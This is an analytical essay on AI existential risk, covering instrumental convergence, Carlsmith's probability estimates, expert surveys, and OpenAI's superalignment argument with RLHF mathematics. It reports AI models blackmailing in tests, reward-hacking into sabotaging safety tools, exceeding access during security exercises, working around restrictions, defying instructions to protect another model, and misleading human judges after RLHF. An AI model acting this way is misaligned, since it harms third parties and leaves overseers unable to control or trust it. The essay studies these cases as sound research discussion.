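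These biases don't amount to a drive to survive. Gallow imagines a system that must choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. A system with random goals may well prefer roulette, even though it could be destroyed, because roulette can lead to many more choices. The biases also don't make any particular act likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

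Gallow also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because the attempt takes a lot of time and usually fails. A system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing from building a factory first. Defenders of Bostrom reply that gathering resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that what counts as a drawback depends on the system's goals, which the argument assumes nobody knows.

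That answer goes too far, because almost any system that wants something done has reason to avoid delay and failure, and greater ability should reduce both. But the milk example shows that convergence depends on how long the task lasts. A system that must keep a country's economy growing for fifty years has far more use for spare power stations than one making a half-hour delivery, and people have much more time in which they might interfere.

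Other philosophers question the logic. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If an act promotes a goal whenever it makes success even slightly more likely, almost any act promotes almost any goal, and a system that does one useful thing has to leave countless others undone. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, denies that rationality requires a system to preserve its goals, because a system that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. This may be right about rationality, but a system that compares possible futures by its present goal will usually give a lower rank to those in which it drops that goal.

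### Training does not draw goals at random

Developers do not choose a model's goals at random. Gallow says that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the many other things it might have wanted. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that this may be hard.

Suppose developers reward the system in the toy case for accepting shutdown, and this training makes shutdown the most valuable outcome nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the values to chance. The probability that staying on is best then falls from 75% to 7.5%. However, a company may run a million copies of one model, and they will all have roughly the same goals. The 7.5% is then closer to the chance that all the copies resist than to the share of copies that do.

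A system that wants to do its assigned task can still be unsafe. If it wanted to finish a bridge, it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop the work. Developers must also train it to accept interruption, respect other people's property and give up when it should. The argument therefore depends on how reliably training instils all of this, including in situations that training didn't cover.

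### Grown rather than designed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training cannot reliably give a model the goals its developers intend. Because developers grow a model instead of writing its goals into it, many different drives could produce the same good behaviour in training, and developers cannot yet tell which ones a model has. The differences may show only when the model has options it never had in training, and by then it may be too powerful to correct.

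Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave people a collection of drives that used to help with this, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, rather than a single overriding wish for descendants. With better technology, people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. By the same reasoning, a model trained to be helpful might come to seek something that went along with helpfulness in training, such as a certain kind of grateful reply. A superintelligent system might find an easier source of such replies than real, satisfied people. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that this would end in catastrophe, but the argument deserves attention even from people who are less certain.

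The analogy with evolution is good evidence that training can miss its target, but much weaker evidence about how far it will miss. Unlike natural selection, developers can test a system in unusual situations, inspect its internal workings and change what training rewards, if imperfectly. Many people also love their children, which is fairly close to what selection favoured.

A common reply is that language models, unlike evolving animals, learn from human writing. Before anyone trains a model to be helpful, it has processed more discussion of kindness, promises and fairness than a person could read in a lifetime. Training may therefore only have to strengthen one of the many characters the model can already imitate, rather than find human values by luck.

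Knowing about values is different from having them, though. A model that can write convincingly as an honest doctor can also write as a swindler. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude threatened to blackmail people in tests published in 2025, and that Anthropic now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, the reply is right that models pick up motives from human text, but these include the motives of fictional villains.

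This explanation also makes the blackmail weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because Claude may have been following a familiar story instead of working out that survival would serve its goals. That would be better news. Developers can change the text a model learns from and how they train it afterwards, and Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If Claude had instead reasoned correctly that blackmail would serve its goals, the behaviour would be more likely to return whenever a capable system had a goal to protect.

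A 2025 Anthropic experiment also provides strong, direct evidence that training may instil goals, or at least habits, that its designers did not intend. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety tools and cooperate with malicious people, although nobody had trained it to do either.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

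A system that does something harmful that nobody asked for may be overreaching in pursuit of its task, like a contractor who cuts through a neighbour's fence to finish on time. It may also be pursuing an aim of its own, like a contractor who secretly keeps a copy of the neighbour's keys for some further plan. Most of the known incidents from real use and testing resemble overreach.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on what it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

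In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm to complete a task. It also found biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, for example by deciding that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

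The evidence for independent aims comes mostly from tests. In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic found that leading models from several companies would take harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its July 2026 case studies include models that acted against a user's instructions for their own reasons, such as protecting another model. This is closer to the behaviour the motive argument predicts.

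Researchers often build such scenarios to put a model under pressure, so the results are better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised this doubt about a test in which Claude kept reporting a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive had told it to stop. Many people would admire an employee who did that. But the case also shows that a system may resist control because of good values, and that it would resist just as firmly if it had misjudged the facts.

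None of these incidents shows a wish to dominate people. A system that sought power for its own sake, or for some long-term plan, would probably collect access it did not need, keep it after the task ended, and hide what it had done. The security incidents were serious, but the models stayed within their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to abandon them.

They are still relevant to the premise about common means, which doesn't require a wish to dominate. A model that treats a restriction as an obstacle and works around it is avoiding interference to reach its goal. The damage is limited when the goal is to finish an exercise. But if a far more capable system treated a government's objections the same way while running a decades-long project, it might disempower people without ever aiming to.

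The absence of evidence for hidden aims is only moderately reassuring, because researchers cannot yet reliably infer a model's motives from what it says about them. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. One of the models was also more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when it was told that no outside observer would see its answers. Current systems also have little to gain from trying to seize power, because people would quickly stop them, so the fact that they haven't tried is little evidence of how a system that could succeed would behave.

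When Anthropic recreated part of the incidents, the worst-behaved model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Training can evidently reduce recklessness, but 30% is still far too high for a system with real power. Anthropic is also unsure how well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour elsewhere.

### Losing control without a hostile system

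People could lose control of their future even if no AI opposed them. The most obvious way is for a small group that wants power to order obedient AI systems to seize it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes disobey or desert, and an army of obedient machines would remove that check.

People could also lose power gradually, without any person or AI intending it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did nearly all the work, those institutions would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. For example, a government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would risk less by displeasing its citizens than one that relied on their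 income tax.

People might lose control to AI gradually, through steps that each look sensible. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so and are winning its customers. A ministry lets AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better and arrive sooner. Officials who want to reverse the change find that nobody remembers how to do the work, and that any country that gives up its AI systems will fall behind the others. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers. Every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so solving the problem of hostile goals would not prevent this loss of control.

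People would keep their votes and property for some time, and could use both to resist. Pensioners live comfortably without working because the law protects their income, and perhaps whole populations could do the same. AI might also help citizens understand what their governments were doing. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to keep the system going. A whole population without work might be more like the citizens of some oil-rich states, who receive generous benefits but have very little say in how their country is run. Those citizens can at least hope for a change of government, whereas people who depended on machines for everything might have no practical way to regain control.

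## How likely the catastrophe is

Two people can agree that a superintelligent system could overpower humanity, and might have a reason to, yet give odds of catastrophe that differ by a factor of thousands. One possible path is enough to show that catastrophe could happen, but its probability depends on how likely it is that companies build such a system, that its goals turn out badly, that nobody notices in time and that attempts to stop it fail. Both people could call all four steps plausible, but if one gives each step a 90% chance and the other gives each 30%, the first puts the chance of catastrophe at 66% and the second puts it below 1%.

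### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and assigned a probability to each. Each probability assumes that the claims before it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running total |
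|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
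| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The relevant kind of AI makes and carries out plans, understands how power over people would affect those plans, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. This standard is lower than superintelligence, because the AI has to beat the best humans at only some tasks. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that the incentives to build such AI would be weak, since collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without anything that plans in this way.

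For the claim about alignment, a system has to be safe only in the situations it would actually meet in use, not in every imaginable one. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, but thought that competition, and perhaps deception by the systems, might still lead people to deploy some unsafe ones. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from the end of human control. Carlsmith thought that people might respond to such accidents with recalls, laws or bans, and therefore put the probability that the damage would escalate to disempowerment at only 40%.

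In May 2022 he added a note that raised the overall probability to above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate claims. Changing the figures for two of those claims can easily change the overall probability.

| Chance that alignment is much harder | Total if feasibility is 65% | Total if feasibility is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 15.0% |

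The 65% for feasibility now looks too low. Companies sell agents that plan, and AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, so 95% is easier to defend in December 2026. The incentives are hardly in doubt any more, and setting their probability to 100% as well brings the middle row to 9.4%. The difficulty of alignment matters more, because informed people still disagree widely about it. Anyone who raises the figure for difficulty will probably raise the later ones too, since systems that are hard to align are also more likely to do damage.

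Carlsmith treated his 5% figure as a rough estimate. His low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Many steps or many routes

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that splitting the argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities pushes the answer down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people who want to sound reasonably unsure will put each step near 50%. Six such steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, although his opinions were the same.

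One cause is that the steps depend on each other. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment is probably hard and governments are probably slow to react, both of which make the next step more likely. People who forget this will underestimate the next step's probability.

The estimate also depends on which outcome someone splits into steps. Soares imagined an argument in which survival requires at least 20 years of preparation, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't require all three, since people might, for example, solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. He added that some events do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. Treating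 such an event as a single step would hide how unlikely it is. Carlsmith's own three-step version also came to about 5%, although he admitted that he was used to the original numbers by then.

The multiplication covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith called the result a lower bound and left out cases in which people use obedient AI to seize power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts sudden catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up. If two further routes each had a 5% chance, and all three were independent, the total risk would be 14%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that avoiding a catastrophe is a weaker goal than reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Even a 1% risk each year adds up to 36% over 45 years.

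If Carlsmith's figures for the premises are about right, 5% is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. But the objection about multiplication isn't enough to raise the estimate to Soares's 77%. His total is so high mainly because he is 95% sure that alignment is much harder, and 95% sure that the resulting systems would disempower people.

### From near-certainty to almost nothing

At the pessimistic end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects present methods to lead to human extinction, but thinks sufficiently aggressive government action could still prevent it. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei consider the risk substantial but think people can reduce it. LeCun thinks there is almost no chance of such a catastrophe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all, because a single number hides the uncertainty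 and variety of opinion that are normal in science.

The estimates below come from several collections. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists those of Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and LeCun, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes Hinton. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio and Amodei. The other three appear in an essay by a mathematician, Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

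| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | The same |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
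| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", with no single definition |

These people are answering different questions. Someone could accept Williams's 70% and also think there is an 80% chance of regulation that cuts the risk to 5%. Their overall estimate should then be 18%, close to Bengio's. One person's answers can also vary widely. Hinton called 10% a reasonable number to give governments, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%.

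### The premises on which people part

In their study of podcast guests, Koçak and colleagues also counted the roots of such disagreements, meaning those that don't follow from another disagreement. On existential risk, about 40% of the roots were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and 11% about values. Facts made up a larger share, 39%, of the premises people used.

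Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks it would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for at least a century, with no second chance after a mistake. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. In Carlsmith's scheme, Yampolskiy and LeCun would differ enormously on whether serious damage grows into disempowerment, even if they agreed on what today's models can do.

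Other optimists reject an earlier premise. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and some argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution produced ours. AI progress in 2026 has weakened the argument about timing, but it has done much less to settle whether trained systems acquire dangerous goals or whether people could recover if they did.

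### What surveys have found

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues and 2,778 took part. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

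Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These points are a good defence against the charge of bias, but the second makes the figure look less like expert judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety.

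AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison in November 2026. Other recent surveys asked different questions or different people. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses, equal to about 4% of the number invited. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. This doesn't contradict the median of 5%, because researchers can think a catastrophe is possible and still worry more about something else.

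A 2026 study concerns much smaller disasters than the 2023 survey, though its results sound more alarming. According to the University of Queensland's announcement, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion. More than a million deaths would also count, though that is still very far from extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports that five of the risks stayed above 10% with practical safety measures.

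The choice of respondents can change the result tenfold. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a slightly reworded version of the question the researchers answered in 2023. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, but the audience had chosen to attend out of interest in the subject. Kauk mentions another gap, roughly tenfold, between specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

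Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10%. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' answers, with nine-tenths falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers add little evidence about the risk, because the models were trained on human writing that includes published surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters.

Meteorologists can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days for which they predicted a 10% chance, but nobody can check these numbers that way, because forecasters have no track record on human extinction. AI Impacts concedes that researchers' guesses are probably unreliable, but argues that they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. That is correct, and it justifies looking into the danger, but a government can't use the guesses to determine whether the chance is 5% or 0.5%.

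For some decisions the difference hardly matters. Even a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of spending on safety research. A government deciding whether to ban the technology would need to know much more, because a ban would also give up any medicines and other benefits AI might bring.

### Could anything prove the claim wrong?

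Some people dismiss the prediction as unfalsifiable. If it comes true, there may be nobody left to record it, and if it doesn't, believers can always say the catastrophe is still to come. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. Still, reaching 2070 safely would hardly refute an estimate of 5%, which implies a 95% chance of doing so.

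The separate premises are easier to test. If agents grew far more capable over ten years but sought power less and less often, even when they had good opportunities, the premise about alignment would lose much of its support. A trillion dollars of damage would be obvious. The premise about total disempowerment is the hardest to test safely, so people have to judge it from smaller failures and how well people recover from them.

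The charge is fair against anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of deception. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that dangerous models fail a certain test 20% of the time while safe ones fail it 5% of the time. A failure should raise the probability of danger from 50% to 80%, and a pass should lower it to about 46%. A pass is only weak evidence of safety because dangerous models usually pass too, but it can't be evidence of danger if a failure is.

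### Does the story serve the companies?

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Strict rules may also burden small rivals more than large companies. O'Donovan and colleagues say that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology they have a political or financial stake in.

Financial interest is a good reason to be careful with statements from AI companies, but a poor explanation of the argument as a whole. Turing, Wiener and Good made versions of the argument long before there was an AI industry. Many of the people who give the highest estimates also want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, so they are unlikely to be promoting them. Financial interest can also push estimates down. LeCun, whose estimate is the lowest in the table, was Meta's chief AI scientist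 for years.

Social ties can bias an estimate, as money can. Carlsmith acknowledged that the people he talked to most about the subject were friends and colleagues "heavily selected" for being worried about it. Such influences matter most when readers have to take a number on trust. Amodei gave his 10–25% without a calculation, so readers have reason to ask what he gains from it. Readers of Carlsmith's report can change the probability of any premise they think his social circle has distorted and recalculate the result.

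### Does it distract from present harms?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future draws attention, research and regulation away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Supporting this claim would require evidence that interest in extinction caused work on present harms to shrink or grow more slowly. Such evidence would be a reason to divide attention differently, but it would not make extinction less likely.

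The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that talk of extinction has not displaced concern about AI's other harms. A year after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, researchers choosing from a list of AI's negative effects most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime, as members of the British public had in an earlier survey. But O'Donovan and colleagues see a mismatch between the 3% of researchers who worry most about existential risk and the prominence of that risk in media and policy. They want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already trouble the public.

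How much reducing AI's present harms competes with preventing a future catastrophe depends on the policy. Testing whether a model can break into computers helps protect against ordinary criminals now and a hostile AI later. But a law that covers only the most powerful models doesn't help someone who was unfairly denied a loan because of a simple scoring program. If that law is the only AI bill the legislature passes that year, that person has to wait for help.

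## OpenAI's 2023 argument that existing methods would not control superintelligence

Estimates of the risk from superintelligence depend heavily on how hard alignment is. OpenAI's post of 5 July 2023 gave a specific reason to expect it to be hard for systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike wrote the post as an announcement rather than a formal argument, but their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

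1. Superintelligence could arrive this decade.
2. It could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even to human extinction.
3. Current techniques for aligning AI, such as RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise it.
4. People will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are.
5. Therefore current techniques will not scale to superintelligence, and steering or controlling one will take scientific and technical breakthroughs.

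The first two premises explain why the problem is urgent, but the technical conclusion depends only on the other two. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 could still agree that RLHF would not control it. OpenAI used "alignment" to mean making AI systems follow human intent.

### What OpenAI did and did not claim

In 2023, OpenAI claimed that nobody had a method for controlling superintelligence, which did not exist yet. It wrote that such a system could be very dangerous, but did not give a probability or say that one would turn against people. It also did not say that its existing techniques were failing on ChatGPT.

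OpenAI called superintelligence alignment a "tractable machine learning problem" and hoped to solve the core technical challenges within four years, though it warned that success was not guaranteed. It gave three reasons for optimism: many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were getting more useful, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. These are good reasons to start a research programme but weak support for a four-year deadline, since nobody knew how much of what worked on existing models would work on far smarter ones. Soon after the announcement, Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he did not know what a solution for superintelligence would look like and doubted that anyone did.

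The conclusion also goes further than the premises support, because the premises concern training a system to do what people intend, while the conclusion covers control as well. People might control a badly aligned system in other ways, such as by keeping it off the internet or cutting its power. OpenAI did not argue in the post that such measures would fail.

### Two assumptions and a standard of proof

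In footnote B, OpenAI mentioned two other assumptions that might fail. The first is that models generalize well, behaving as well in use as they did in training. A model that was honest in a million short training conversations might not be honest after a year of running a company's accounts. The second is that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A model that could tell when people were watching might behave well only then, and training would reward it for this. If either assumption failed, training could go wrong even with perfect judges.

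OpenAI said in footnote C that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. A method that worked would therefore not be enough if nobody could show that it worked. That standard seems right for a technology that could kill everyone, although the community could be convinced and still be wrong. If OpenAI could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped that its findings would help people "plan appropriately", but it did not promise to stop building more capable systems.

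### The May 2023 post on governance

Six weeks earlier, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that leading developers coordinate, perhaps by limiting how fast capabilities could grow each year, and that an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect and audit the most powerful systems. They said people would also need the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question.

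The July post took up that third requirement and said more bluntly that OpenAI had no solution. The May post had left open the possibility that partial answers existed.

The May post also explains why OpenAI would build something it did not know how to control. OpenAI expected enormous benefits and thought stopping development would be difficult and risky, because costs were falling and more organisations were taking part. Stopping everyone would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. But the authority OpenAI proposed would also need to monitor developers around the world, for example by tracking computing power and energy use. If such monitoring is practical enough to enforce safety standards, a halt is probably more practical than the post suggests.

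### How RLHF turns judgements into behaviour

RLHF was the only current technique that OpenAI named in its argument. It has four steps.

1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A human judge picks the better one. Judges repeat this for a great many pairs.
3. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the judges' choices. It gives each answer a score, r.
4. Further training makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

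Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. In the most common version, the reward model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If answers A and B have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring A. The chance is 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these chances.

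Suppose A is a convincing wrong answer, B is a correct but clumsy one, and judges prefer A 60% of the time. A 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model learns to score A 0.41 points higher than B. These scores predict the judges' preferences perfectly, which is what the model is trained to do, but its training data doesn't record which answer is true.

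The fourth step can turn this small difference into a large one. In an idealised version, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.41β), or about 1.5^β, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes the model always gives one of these two answers and initially gives the wrong one 20% of the time.

| Training pressure, β | Wrong answers if judges prefer the wrong one 60% of the time | Wrong answers if judges prefer the correct one 60% of the time |
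|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

The last column shows why RLHF works well on ordinary tasks. Judges who are right only 60% of the time can train a model that is almost always right, provided their mistakes are scattered. When most judges make the same mistake, RLHF fails, and more training makes the result worse. "Reliably" in OpenAI's fourth premise therefore has to mean that judges tend to prefer the better answer, even if they often make mistakes. A system much smarter than its judges is dangerous here because it could find answers that fool most of them.

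Models already exploit shared mistakes. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user expressed a false belief and had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased false agreement on the questions where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

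*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affected people's ability to judge a model's work. The judges had between three and ten minutes to decide whether the work was correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, although nobody had trained it to deceive. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. More time would probably have helped the judges, but even a month might be too short to check the work of a much smarter system.

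The third premise still largely holds. Developers depend less directly on human judges than in 2023 because they make more use of automatic tests and model graders, but people still choose the tests and read the results. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that alignment was still "on easy mode" because researchers could read and understand what their models produced. He expected that many current approaches would no longer work the same way once researchers could not understand those outputs.

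### When checking is easier than doing

The fourth premise is easier to dispute, because people often judge work they could not have done themselves. Leike told Filan that recognising a good alignment paper is much easier than writing one, and he based much of his research plan on this difference.

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding one. Suppose a logical formula has 1,000 variables, each either true or false. Finding values that make the formula true might take longer than the age of the universe, but if an AI supplies them, a simple program can check them almost instantly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, a debate between AIs would let a person check the answers to much harder problems too. But it also argues that an AI's main advantage may be that it has learned facts about the world that people have not. For example, an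 AI might have learned from millions of medical records that a drug harms one patient in 10,000. It could not prove this in a few lines, and a doctor might need an enormous trial to check it.

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to check an AI's work, but people still have to do some of the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With such a certificate, nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, and nobody had yet done so when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

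Some mathematicians want more than a correct proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a flood of unread proofs uses up the limited attention mathematicians need to understand results. These are serious concerns about mathematics as a human activity, but they matter less for safety, because an engineer can rely on a well-tested checker without understanding every proof. That is far better than relying on the AI that wrote the proofs. The greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "this system will not harm people" as a statement Lean can check.

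Most work has no certificate, and people may miss errors in it that they are able to understand. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes made a planted mistake. When the mistake caused an automatic check to fail, participants readily noticed it. When the checks passed, they fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. Of the confidence ratings they gave in cases where they failed to fix it, 79% were four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of these hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

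Each task involved a single function that a competent programmer could understand completely, so many of these failures probably came from too little scrutiny rather than too little ability. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the mistake. Their success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three solutions, although their confidence hardly changed. Better checking habits would therefore help with tasks of this size.

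Large AI companies produce far more work than people can review carefully. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that AI produces at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work is too advanced for experts to understand. If so, people could lose the ability to supervise AI before anyone builds a superintelligence.

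### When people have help from AI

An AI can help people judge another AI's work. Leike gave Filan the example of a model that reads code and writes a critique of it. A programmer who would never have found a bug may easily confirm it once the critique points it out. But the person must know something about the subject. When OpenAI tried this with people who could not program, those people did not know what questions to ask.

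Filan's more basic objection was that if people reward the critiques they find convincing, they may train a model to write critiques that merely sound good, which is the original fault of RLHF. Leike agreed this was a valid concern and wanted to measure it. One way is to plant a flaw in a piece of work and compare how often a model can detect the flaw with how often it mentions the flaw in a critique. A large gap would mean the model was failing to report problems it could recognise.

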